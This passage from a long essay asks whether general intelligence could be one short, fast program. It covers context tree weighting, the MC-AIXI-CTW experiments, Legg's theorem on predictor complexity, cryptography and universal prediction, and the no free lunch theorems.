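The agent learns using only prediction suffix trees, instead of AIXI's class of all programs. Each tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, and how many it uses depends on what those bits are. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if that bit is a 1, but the last two if it is a 0. Context tree weighting, an algorithm that Willems, Shtarkov and Tjalkens published in 1995, averages the predictions of every tree that uses at most the last D bits.

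A tree keeps two counts for each context it distinguishes: the number of zeros, a, and the number of ones, b, that have followed that context. It then gives a 1 the probability

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

This is one half at first, and 0.9 after four ones in a row. To average over all the trees, the algorithm starts with the longest contexts and works back to the empty one. At each context it mixes two options, "stop here" and "split on one more past bit", with a weight of one half each:

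P(context) = ½ × (probability of the bits seen here, from the counts) + ½ × P(context with an earlier 0) × P(context with an earlier 1)

Contexts of the maximum length D can't split, so P there is just the probability from the counts.

For example, let D be 1 and let the data be 01010101, preceded by a 1 that serves only as context. There are two possible trees. The no-memory tree counts all the bits together and gives the eight bits the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2, 5/12, 1/2 and 7/16, whose product is about 0.00107. The one-bit-memory tree counts the bits that follow a 1 separately from those that follow a 0. The four bits after a 1 are all zeros, and the four after a 0 are all ones. Each group has a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 7/8, or about 0.273, so the two together have a probability of about 0.0748. As the trees started with equal weights, the one-bit-memory tree now has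 0.0748 / (0.0748 + 0.00107), or 98.6%, of the weight. It gives the next bit a 90% chance of being 0, the no-memory tree gives it 50%, and the mixture gives it about 89%.

The number of trees grows extremely fast with depth. A tree either stops or splits into two smaller trees, each of which can take any permitted form, so the number for depth D is one more than the square of the number for depth D − 1. For depths 1 to 5 this gives 2, 5, 26, 677 and 458,330. At depth 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several of their tests, the number of trees has about 10^28 digits. Yet each new bit has only one context of each length, so the algorithm updates only D + 1 pairs of counts, and the computation per update is proportional to the depth.

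### One procedure or 458,330?

At depth 5, this learner is both a committee of 458,330 models, each with its own weight, and a table of 63 pairs of counts with a one-line rule for combining them. The two descriptions are equivalent, as they were for Solomonoff's predictor, but the computer stores only the table, where a single pair of counts can serve a huge number of trees. Multiplication covers many trees in one step. At depth 2, for example, each of the two one-bit contexts can stop or split, so (stop + split) × (stop + split) covers four trees.

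We can therefore infer little about how many parts a machine has from the size of the ensemble in its mathematics. The trees also are not specialists for different domains, since they differ only in how much of the past they use. One uniform rule can still produce separate knowledge for each domain, stored in the counts. If one agent played tic-tac-toe and poker in turn, many contexts would come up in only one of the games, and the counts for those contexts would reflect only that game.

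The procedure is short, fast and uniform, which seems to support the single-optimiser hypothesis. But it is fast because the trees share contexts, so one calculation serves many of them, and AIXI's class of all programs has no such structure. According to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026), efficient prediction in Solomonoff's style would be possible if there were a feasible way to estimate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string within a given time. Without something like that, context tree weighting is efficient only where the recent past is a good guide to what comes next.

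### The tests of 2010

Veness and colleagues tried their agent on nine small problems. The experiments are now of historical interest, but they remain the best-known test of an agent built directly from AIXI's formula. The table gives the settings for eight of the problems, and the experience and computing time the agent needed to play almost optimally.

| Problem | Past bits used | Steps planned ahead | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
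|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tic-tac-toe | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The agent reached near-optimal play on all eight, but sometimes very slowly. It took five million cycles to learn Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards. The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random.

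In the tiger problem, one door hides a tiger (−100 points) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening loses a point and gives the tiger's true position 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average, but opening one after hearing the same answer twice gains about 6.7. In the extended version, the agent starts in a chair, can hear the tiger only while seated, and must stand up before it can open a door. In this version, the tree search earned 3.97 points per cycle, while a simpler planner that compared only the next actions, without building a tree, lost 0.97. On the other seven problems, the two planners scored the same or nearly the same. Veness and colleagues suspect that multi-step planning mattered less in these problems than an accurate model.

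The ninth problem was a version of Pacman in which the agent couldn't see the whole maze. It has about 10^60 possible states, and nobody knows the best way to play it. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when Pacman can eat them, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors.

The competitors were U-Tree, which splits histories into finer categories when it finds differences that affect reward, and Active-LZ, which learns with a data compression method. MC-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both wherever the team could compare them. Active-LZ has to list every possible percept in each cycle, so it couldn't finish tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time. U-Tree became too slow for long runs, and it had no public reference code, so the team wrote its own version and tuned it for each problem too.

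These results are weaker evidence for a single general optimiser than they first appear. The same code handled mazes, card games and Pacman, but it started learning from scratch each time, so the tests don't show whether one agent could learn all nine problems. For each problem, people chose how far back the agent looked, how far ahead it planned and how much it explored. They also decided in advance which features of the game it would perceive. The Pacman agent received 16 bits indicating where there were walls, whether a ghost or food was in view, how near it could smell food, and whether a power pill was active. Working all this out from the pixels on the screen would have been much harder.

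Veness and colleagues call it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound. Veness later added that with a reasonable amount of data it can exploit only very simple structure, and that otherwise it does little better than learning by rote. He said a hundred years of Moore's law would improve it significantly, but agreed that it was badly suited to telling two faces apart in photographs. This agent would therefore fail at least one of the three jobs in our running example.

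### How short is the code?

People who argue that intelligence is simple want to know how long these agents' programs are. Informal estimates for AIXItl range from one page of code to about 300 lines. At 40 characters a line, 300 lines come to 96,000 bits. The compiled program for MC-AIXI-CTW was about 3 megabytes, or 24 million bits, nearly all of which was fast mathematics libraries. These are rough upper limits, since someone could probably write either program more compactly.

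We can't infer from either figure how short an efficient general intelligence could be. AIXItl is short because it isn't designed to be fast, and MC-AIXI-CTW stays within a few megabytes because its models are so limited. The figure for MC-AIXI-CTW also leaves out the counts the program learns and the encodings people designed for each problem.

### Adding background knowledge

The agent could handle a wider range of problems if its trees could test any yes-or-no property of the history, not just whether a particular bit, such as the last one, was a 1. Veness and colleagues suggested this in 2010, and Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng built such an agent in *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022). The properties are written in formal logic, so a designer can use existing knowledge of a problem.

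Averaging over a long list of questions would take too much computation, so the agent first shortens the list. It takes many random subsets of the questions and checks which ones help to predict each level of reward. It keeps a question if it is useful in enough of the subsets that include it. Context tree weighting then makes predictions from the answers to the remaining questions, and the agent plans its actions with the same kind of tree search. Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested the agent on controlling epidemics in large networks of contacts between people, and called it the richest direct approximation of AIXI so far.

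This improves on looking at recent bits, and it follows Hutter's practical advice about special-purpose methods. It also moves some of the intelligence into the list of questions. Good questions about an epidemic would be of little use in chess, so someone has to write new ones or build a system that can invent them. The averaging and planning stay the same across problems, but much of the knowledge that makes them effective is specific to one domain.

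### Training a network to imitate the ideal

Another approach is to train a neural network to do the averaging. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs, ran them, and trained networks to predict each next symbol of the output. Many programs could have produced a given sequence, so the best prediction is a weighted average over all of them, which is what Solomonoff's predictor computes. With unlimited data and ever looser limits on the programs, the network would converge on Solomonoff's predictor, provided that it could represent that predictor and that training could find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call these last two assumptions unrealistic.

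Their programs used a language with seven instructions and ran for at most 1,000 steps. The team also trained networks on sequences from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. On these sequences, the largest Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicted almost exactly as context tree weighting did, although nobody had given it the recursion. This similarity doesn't show whether the network contains anything that corresponds to trees.

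The results for more general prediction were modest. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate at 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In separate tests, Transformers trained directly on the tree sequences or the algorithmic tasks failed on sequences four times longer than those in training. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

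Random programs are also a poor guide to the problems people care about. A random program could print a chess program, but the chance is negligible. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that one can favour some programs over others without losing universality in the limit, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. In their own programming language, better sampling produced 137 times as many "interesting" programs. They note that language models have an advantage here because their training text was written by people and already reflects human tasks.

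*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows why the choice of training data matters so much. The ideal predictor's error bound is of the order of log(1/w) for an environment with weight w. For a predictor that only approximates the ideal one, it becomes

log(1/w) + η/w

where η measures how far the approximation falls short on average. Take an environment with a weight of 2^(−30) and a shortfall of one millionth. The first term is about 21 and the second about 1,070, so the guarantee is some fifty times weaker. With a weight of 2^(−100), the second term is about 10^24 and the guarantee is worthless. The network might still do well there, but its excellent average gives us no reason to expect it. A trained predictor can therefore be nearly ideal overall and still have only a limited set of domains in which the theory vouches for it.

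*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) applies the same idea to commercial systems. It treats a language model, together with the procedure that picks each next word, as a particular Turing machine. The same is true of any program, so this doesn't tell us how general a language model is.

Theorists have also found universal agents that are structured differently from AIXI. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI, which replaces the exhaustive search for a plan with a weighted mixture of policies. A policy gains weight when it correctly predicts what the agent itself does. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) describe AIQI, which has no model of the environment and directly predicts how much reward will follow from an action. They prove that it is ε-optimal in the long run, whereas all earlier agents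 with such proofs relied on an environment model. These results further weaken AIXI's division between predictor and planner, but they concern ideal agents and don't supply a fast program.

Genewein and colleagues still call scalable practical algorithms "elusive", and compare AIXI's theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. But they think the theory lends some support to how laboratories now build AI. Training a very large network to predict text can count as compression with limited resources, and AIXI's formula would suggest adding explicit search and planning. They leave open how much planning such networks already learn to do internally when developers train them further with rewards.

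## Can one short program predict everything and still be fast?

Anna Salamon made this question exact while writing a paper on how complicated intelligence is and what that means for AI forecasts. She let k(x, y) be the length of the shortest program that reaches intelligence x using at most y steps of computation, and measured intelligence by Legg and Hutter's weighted average of reward over all computable environments. If y is unlimited, agents like AIXItl suggest that k(x, y) is small for every level of intelligence a program can reach. Salamon asked how small, and the estimates of one page to 300 lines of code for AIXItl were replies to her question.

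People who think intelligence is simple usually make a stronger claim, that k(x, y) stays small when y is a feasible amount of computation. One reply to Salamon cited a theorem by Shane Legg as showing that great intelligence must be complex, which would count against even the weaker claim.

### A sequence that always does the opposite

Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) sets generous conditions for predictors, which are programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one. A predictor can use any amount of time and data. It learns a sequence if it makes only a finite number of wrong guesses, even if nobody can tell which one was the last.

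Under these conditions, some very simple predictors learn very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million coin tosses followed by zeros forever, even though the shortest program for such a sequence nearly always has about a million bits. Every computable sequence also has a predictor about as short as the program that generates it, because the predictor can ignore the data and run that program.

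No predictor learns every computable sequence, for the reason Putnam gave. Legg's addition was to measure the complexity of the sequence that a given predictor can't learn:

1. Take any predictor p, and suppose its shortest program has c bits.
2. Build Putnam's contrary program, which keeps running p on the bits so far and printing the opposite of its guess.
3. This program consists of p and a few fixed lines that flip its guesses. The complexity of its output is therefore at most c plus a constant, which is the same for every predictor.
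4. On this sequence p guesses wrong every time, so it never learns it.
5. Now suppose that p learns every sequence of complexity n or less. The contrary sequence can't be among them, so its complexity is more than n. It follows that c plus the constant is also more than n.

So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more. If the fixed lines take 200 bits, for example, no predictor shorter than 9,800 bits learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000. The argument also applies to people, if a computer can simulate a brain. In matching pennies, where one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen, a program with a perfect simulation of the guesser would win every round.

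Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. His predictor runs all programs of up to n bits side by side. Some of them will print forever, while others will stop or get stuck, and no general method can tell which. If the predictor waited for a stuck program to print its next bit, it would wait forever. Legg therefore builds in h, the number of these programs that never stop printing. To predict bit k + 1, the predictor waits until h programs have printed that many bits, then copies that bit from one whose first k bits match the data. Early on, the h programs may include some that will get stuck later, so the predictor can make mistakes. Once k is large enough, only the programs that print forever get that far, and the mistakes end. Writing down h takes about n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, which is 1,021 bits when n is 1,000, and the rest of the predictor has a fixed length.

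Nobody can prove which value of h is right when n is large. Legg shows that any consistent system of axioms has a limit on n, above which it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could then search all possible proofs in order until it found one, and print the predictor it was about. The program would need only the axioms, code for checking proofs and the number 1,000,000, which takes 20 bits. The predictor would then have a short description, but we have just seen that its complexity must be about a million. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms the limit is around n = 1,000. At n = 2,000, one of roughly 2^2001 candidate values of h gives a working predictor, but no proof can identify it.

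Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. He also shows that the sequences that cause this problem are all extremely slow to compute, which affects how much it should worry a designer.

### A short program that learns every fast sequence

One fixed, short program learns to predict every sequence whose nth bit some program can produce within 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n. This limit allows about 10^30 steps by the hundredth bit, so it includes any source that prints its bits at a practical speed.

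After seeing n bits, Legg's predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It keeps the programs that have printed at least n + 1 bits and whose output starts with the observed data. It then orders these programs, putting shorter ones first, and guesses the next bit printed by the first program. Only finitely many wrong programs come before the right one, and each eventually contradicts the data or stops printing, so at some point the predictor stops making mistakes.

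The predictor is too slow to be practical, though. After 40 bits, it has to run about 2^41 programs for 2^41 steps each, or 2^82 steps in total. That would take 153 million years at a billion steps a second. A machine a billion times faster could do it in eight weeks, but with ten more bits of data it would need 160,000 years. The predictor also can't run a program until it has seen as many bits as the program contains. If the shortest fast program for a sequence has 1,000 bits, a prediction based on that program takes about 2^2002 steps, a number with 603 digits.

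This lemma is consistent with the theorem, even though it gives a short predictor that learns sequences of unlimited complexity, because it covers only sequences whose nth bit can be computed within 2^n steps. The contrary program has to run the predictor before it can output the opposite of each prediction, so it is always at least as slow as the predictor. For Legg's short predictor, the contrary program takes more than 2^(2n) steps to reach the nth bit. This is well over the limit, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that the predictor will learn the resulting sequence. Raising the limit to 2^(2^n) steps would keep the predictor short but make it even slower.

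The theorem becomes relevant again when the predictor has to be about as fast as the source. Flipping a bit takes almost no time, so a sequence that contradicts a fast predictor's every prediction can be generated nearly as fast as the predictor runs. To learn every sequence that programs of up to n bits can generate at slightly below the predictor's own speed, the predictor must itself be about n bits long. A much slower predictor can learn the same sequences with a short fixed program, so designers can trade time for length, although time is the scarce resource when sources run at a practical speed.

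Salamon's function is also less strict than Legg's theorem because it uses an average. The contrary sequence of a 1,000-bit predictor has a weight of only about 2^(−1000) in that average, so failing to learn it barely lowers the score. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that k(x, y) is large unless x is extremely close to perfect. This is partly a weakness of the measure, because a program that simulates chess and an opponent might well be longer than 1,000 bits on an ordinary universal machine, and skill at chess would then add almost nothing to an agent's score.

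### Sharing the time among all programs

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a less wasteful way to run all programs, for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. His universal search gives each program a share of the running time that halves with every extra bit of length, and checks their outputs. If a program of ℓ bits can find and check a solution in T steps, universal search needs about 2^ℓ × T steps. The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so universal search is slower than the best program by only a constant factor. But for a program of only 100 bits, that factor is about 10^30.

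In 2002 Hutter reduced the factor to 5, plus some additive terms. His algorithm spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time, and the rest running the program with the lowest proven time limit. The time this search takes doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it is exponential in the length of the proof it has to find. So there are short programs that are almost as fast as any other on large enough problems, but the constants are too large for any computer.

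Each method uses a single procedure for every problem, and that procedure runs whichever program does best on the problem, like the program-searching solver in our earlier comparison. Neither method can be fast on a problem if no fast program for it exists.

### Why cryptography gets in the way

Cryptography depends on problems of this kind. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the quest for unbreakable encryption* (2023) explains that encryption relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but almost impossible to reverse efficiently. Multiplication is a likely example. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product. In theoretical work, "efficient" means that the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A one-way function must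 also be hard to reverse for typical inputs, not just for a few.

Given any one-way function, cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret key into a long stream of bits that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the key has 256 bits. The stream is quick to generate and has a short description, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon learn it. After 300 bits, almost certainly only one key fits the data. But without a shortcut, finding that key could mean trying all 2^256 possibilities, about 10^77. An efficient predictor would still get about half the bits wrong, however much of the stream it was given.

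A predictor that already contained the 256-bit key would be fast and always right. A program without the key could find it by trial and error if it had unlimited time, but in a realistic amount of time it could only guess. So k(x, y) can depend sharply on y.

Pseudorandom streams show that efficient universal prediction is impossible if one-way functions exist. Impagliazzo and Levin (1990), in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances than Picking Uniformly at Random*, argued that the converse also holds. They consider running a universal machine for T steps with coin tosses as its program. Let M(x) be the probability that the output starts with x. The probability that the next bit after x is a 1 is then roughly M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). This is a version of Solomonoff's predictor with a time limit.

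These probabilities are far too small to estimate by running random programs and counting. But the function that turns the machine's input into its output is easy to compute and, if one-way functions don't exist, also easy to reverse for typical outputs. One can then find inputs that lead to x and estimate their number. This gives a good estimate of M(x) for nearly all the data from any unknown source that runs within T steps. Impagliazzo and Levin conclude that any given level of technology allows "either universal extrapolation or cryptography, but not both". They left the details for a later paper, and a full proof took more than thirty years to appear.

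### If one-way functions do not exist

That proof came from Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*. Pessiland is one of five possible worlds Impagliazzo used to classify what might be true about hard problems. In it, some problems with easily checked solutions are hard even in typical cases, yet one-way functions don't exist. Researchers considered it the worst of the five because it offers neither fast algorithms nor secure codes. Hirahara and Nanashima call it "a wonderland for machine learning". There, one generic prediction algorithm could efficiently solve several learning tasks that theorists usually treat separately, such as tracking a source that keeps changing and finding a nearly optimal rule when no rule fits the data perfectly. This is about as close as theory comes to a world where the single-optimiser hypothesis is true, at least for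 prediction.

Even there, the guarantee covers only typical sources, because the prediction algorithm's running time can grow exponentially with a source's computational depth. A source has high computational depth if its description can be much shorter when we ignore how long it takes to run. An example would be a program containing a million-bit table that a 1,000-bit program could regenerate, but only after centuries of computation.

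Hirahara and Nanashima's *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (2025) removes this exception by making a stronger assumption, that an efficient algorithm can estimate the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of every string for every time limit. The estimate may be slightly too high, or too low as long as it isn't below the string's ordinary Kolmogorov complexity. If so, a single algorithm can efficiently predict any source that is an s-bit program running within t steps.

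How much data it needs depends on s and on two tolerances, ε and δ. Each round is the prediction of one symbol, and the predicted probabilities may be off by more than ε in at most a share δ of the rounds. The table leaves out constant factors. Its example uses a 1,000-bit source that prints one bit per round, with ε and δ both set to 0.1.

| Predictor | Rounds needed | Example | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
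| General algorithm, for symbols of n bits | s × n² / (ε⁶δ⁵), times logarithmic factors | At least 10^14 | Polynomial in t |
| Algorithm that knows the number of rounds in advance | s / (ε²δ) | 1,000,000 | t to a power proportional to 1/δ |
| Minimum for any predictor | s/ε² + s/δ | 110,000 | Unlimited |

The s/δ part of the minimum has a simple proof that resembles Legg's. A source of s bits has room for a list of about s/2 arbitrary bits, which it prints first. For any predictor, some list contradicts every guess, so the predictor fails in at least s/2 rounds. For these failures to be at most a share δ of all rounds, there must be at least s/(2δ) rounds. The minimum applies to both single optimisers and ensembles, and extra computation doesn't lower it. With the same tolerances, learning a source of a billion bits would take on the order of 110 billion rounds.

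The assumption is probably false, because it rules out one-way functions, which mathematicians suspect exist. It would hold if problems with easily checked solutions were easy to solve in typical cases. If one-way functions do exist, this theorem doesn't give us a fast universal predictor.

### A predictor that matches every efficient rival

The 2025 paper also contains an algorithm that works without any unproven assumption. To predict the next bit, it does the following:

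1. Cut the data so far into blocks of a fixed length, with an unfinished block at the end.
2. Draw a random program, let it read all the finished blocks, and run it for a limited time.
3. If its output starts with the unfinished block, guess the bit that it prints next. Otherwise draw another program, and make an arbitrary guess if all the permitted draws fail.

Hirahara and Nanashima prove that if any efficient algorithm can predict a source to within a given tolerance, this one can too, with a suitable time limit. They also prove that such an algorithm exists exactly when one can efficiently compress the data block by block, using the earlier blocks to shorten the description of each new one. The guarantee covers only predictions of the next bit, to a fixed accuracy.

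The algorithm is itself a mixture over programs. Its random draws favour short programs, as Solomonoff's weights do, and step 3 discards any program that contradicts the unfinished block. The probability that the algorithm guesses 1 is therefore roughly the weighted share of the remaining programs that print a 1. But each guess comes from a single program, and the computer holds only the data and one program at a time.

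In one respect, this procedure looks more like DragonGod's ensemble than AIXI does. Its programs only have to reproduce the current block and can look up the earlier ones, whereas a program in AIXI's sum must account for the agent's whole history. If one block records a chess game and the next a delivery round, a chess program can do best in the first and a street program in the second. A general learner that studies the earlier blocks could also do best in both. The procedure allows either outcome, as AIXItl does, so we can't tell from its design whether it will rely on specialists.

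The algorithm is efficient only in theory. Each additional bit in the unfinished block can halve the chance that a random program reproduces the block, so the number of draws can approach 2 to the power of the block length. For tolerances of 0.1, the settings in Hirahara and Nanashima's proof lead to blocks of 400 million bits, so a single guess can take 2^400,000,000 draws or more. This number doesn't grow with the amount of data, so it counts as a constant and the running time is still polynomial. Hirahara and Nanashima acknowledge that a large hidden constant may make the algorithm too slow to use. They contrast it with large language models, which work well in practice but may not be optimal in theory, and ask whether some algorithm could combine the advantages of both.

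### Are one-way functions still unproven?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly proved that one-way functions exist or that they don't. This problem is closely connected to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If P equals NP, every function that is easy to compute is easy to reverse, so a proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P and NP differ. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* reports that P versus NP is still an open question.

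AI systems did produce proofs on some related questions in the autumn. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that even the best possible method for solving 3-SAT needs an amount of work that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with at most three variables each. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published computer-checked proofs that the hypothesis is false, based on algorithms their models had found.

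These algorithms take less than exponential time, but they aren't necessarily polynomial or useful in practice. OpenAI was reasonably sure that its result broke no encryption. This is plausible partly because a cipher written as a 3-SAT problem can have many more variables than its key has bits, so even a subexponential algorithm may take longer than trying every key.

In November the two companies published computer-checked proofs that VP and VNP differ. The VP versus VNP question is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and concerns which polynomials can be computed by a short series of additions and multiplications. The result doesn't by itself imply that P and NP differ, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. Even that proof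 wouldn't establish that one-way functions exist, because some NP problems could be hard on average without one-way functions existing, a scenario known as Pessiland.

CryptoPotato's *Scott Aaronson Is 'Virtually Certain' OpenAI or Anthropic Has Cryptography 'Bombshells'* reports that Aaronson has heard rumours of an unpublished polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers. Neither company has confirmed this, and Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) notes that AI hasn't publicly broken any widely used encryption. If the rumours are true, multiplying primes isn't a one-way function, but other functions still could be. Universal prediction would become efficient only if every candidate one-way function failed.

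### Hard sequences and separate parts

If one-way functions exist, no fast program can predict everything that other fast programs generate. The same limit applies to an ensemble, because a team of fast predictors with a fast way of combining them is itself a fast predictor, so it can't predict pseudorandom streams either. Each stream does have a perfect specialist, which is the generator with the right key built in, but no efficient procedure can identify that specialist from a sample of the stream. DragonGod's glue would have to do this, so it can't work efficiently for every domain that has an efficient specialist. Neither hypothesis can therefore be true unless it is limited to the kinds of domain found in the real world.

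Those domains need not contain anything like a pseudorandom stream. Encrypted messages are common, but people who can't predict the next bit of one are no less intelligent for it. Cryptographers also have to work hard to remove every useful pattern from their output. Nobody has to discover a secret 256-bit key to choose a chess move, plan a delivery round or recognise a face. Cryptography therefore can't show that real problems are hard, though they may still be, depending on how much structure real data have.

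Legg's theorem doesn't show that a powerful predictor needs separate parts either. Almost all of the 1,021 bits in our example encode the number h, which the predictor uses in the same way for every sequence, whether it comes from chess or from images of faces. A predictor could likewise need a billion bits of knowledge and apply all of it in every domain. The person who told Salamon that great intelligence must be complex may have been right, but a complex mind doesn't have to be made of separate parts. Conversely, AIXItl has separate parts although its description is short.

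Legg thought the only reasonable way forward might be to further restrict both the sequences and the predictors, and to consider how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually succeeds. He expected this to be much harder to analyse. It would also require theorists to decide which sequences they can reasonably expect a predictor to encounter.

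## Do the no free lunch theorems rule out a single general learner?

According to the no free lunch theorems, if all possible problems are equally likely, all learning methods perform equally well on average, and so do all search methods. In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, DragonGod calls these theorems a reason to be strongly sceptical of a single general optimiser. They are weaker evidence than that, mainly because they also apply to a team of specialists, which is itself a method.

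### Three photographs

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the version of the theorems for supervised learning, in which a learner studies labelled examples and then labels new ones. For example, suppose a courier has three photographs, and each either shows the recipient (yes) or doesn't (no). There are eight possible ways to label them. A face matcher is given the labels of the first two, both yes, and has to guess the third. Only two labelings still fit, yes-yes-yes and yes-yes-no, so either guess is right in one of them and wrong in the other.

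The same happens with any other pair of labels. So if all eight labelings are equally likely, every rule is right half the time, including "copy the majority", "do the opposite of the majority" and "always guess no". Studying the pictures doesn't help, because every way of matching labels to pictures is equally likely. The theorem extends this to any number of inputs, as long as we score the learner only on inputs it hasn't seen, since it could otherwise gain by memorising the examples.

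Prediction rules have the same distribution of mistakes across all possible histories, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, consider someone who predicts on three mornings in a row whether breakfast will be tasty. There are 128 possible prediction rules and eight possible histories. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in the remaining one.

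Unequal weights can break the tie. Suppose yes-yes-yes and no-no-no each have probability 1/4, and the other six labelings have probability 1/12 each. After two yeses, the third label is yes with probability 3/4. A matcher that copies the first two labels when they agree, and tosses a coin when they don't, is right two thirds of the time. A matcher that predicts the opposite when they agree, and also tosses a coin when they don't, is right one third of the time. Anyone who thinks photographs from one folder tend to show the same person already accepts weights of roughly this kind.

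Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that equal weights are not neutral, because they amount to assuming that learning is impossible. Under equal weights, the next label is always fifty-fifty, however many the learner has seen. Without that assumption, a weaker result still holds in most standard settings: for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation where it does badly and another learner does well. This result resembles Putnam's argument about sequences that contradict a predictor. It implies that every such learner has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others that fit the same data. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) argues that people wrongly cite Wolpert's paper to show that one model can't be best at everything, when the paper's main lesson is that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions.

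### Searching for the best option

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the counterpart for search. There is a finite set of options, each with a hidden score. A search method tries an option, learns its score and uses what it has learned to pick the next one. Let f be an assignment of scores to options, and let d be the list of scores a method has found after trying m different options. For any two methods a and b:

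Σ(f) P(d | f, m, a) = Σ(f) P(d | f, m, b)

The sum covers every possible assignment f. Both methods produce each list of scores equally often, so they perform equally well on any measure of success that depends only on those scores. On average, a method that moves towards higher scores finds the highest one no sooner than a method that moves towards lower ones or picks at random.

Wolpert and Macready count how many different options a method tries and ignore computing time. They also consider only methods that learn about an option by trying it. This leaves out branch and bound, which discards whole groups of options after examining incomplete ones. If the first five stops on a delivery round already take longer than the best complete route so far, a planner can reject every route that begins with them. Chess engines prune lines of play in a similar way, so the theorem doesn't cover how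 engineers do two of the three jobs in our running example.

Igel and Toussaint prove in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that the tie holds exactly when shuffling the scores among the options never changes the probability of an assignment, so the assignments don't all have to be equally likely. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, every method needs 2.5 tries on average to find it. If the prize is never in the fourth box and is equally likely to be in any of the others, opening the fourth box last takes two tries on average, and opening it first takes three.

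Few sets of problems meet this condition. With four options and two possible scores, it holds for only 31 of the 65,535 sets of assignments. With eight options, the share is less than one in 10^74. Real problems aren't drawn from random sets, though, so their structure provides a better argument. Similar options usually have similar scores. Swapping two neighbouring stops rarely changes the length of a delivery round by much, but it could if we shuffled the lengths among the routes. Igel and Toussaint prove that any limit of this kind on how sharply scores change between neighbours breaks the condition. Some methods must then do better than others on some measure, though perhaps only slightly. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports differences in efficiency on small sets of functions for a type of algorithm common in routing and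 scheduling.

Unequal weights can help with learning without helping with search. The weights on the three photographs depend only on how many labels are yes, so shuffling the labels doesn't change them. With these unequal weights, a matcher can predict the third label better than chance, but a courier looking for a picture of the recipient gains nothing by choosing carefully which photograph to turn over next.

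Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, found a similar gap when they gave simple assignments more weight, as Solomonoff induction does. Search methods no longer perform equally well on average, but every method's expected number of tries to find the best option still grows in proportion to the number of options. Part of the reason is that some simple problems are hard to search. For example, specifying which of a million boxes holds a prize takes only about 20 bits, plus a little more to describe the set-up, but finding the prize takes about half a million tries on average. Predicting what each box contains is easy, since "empty" is right for 999,999 of them. Everitt and colleagues add that the constant of proportionality may be tiny, so their result doesn't rule out large differences between methods in practice.

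### Choosing a specialist is also learning

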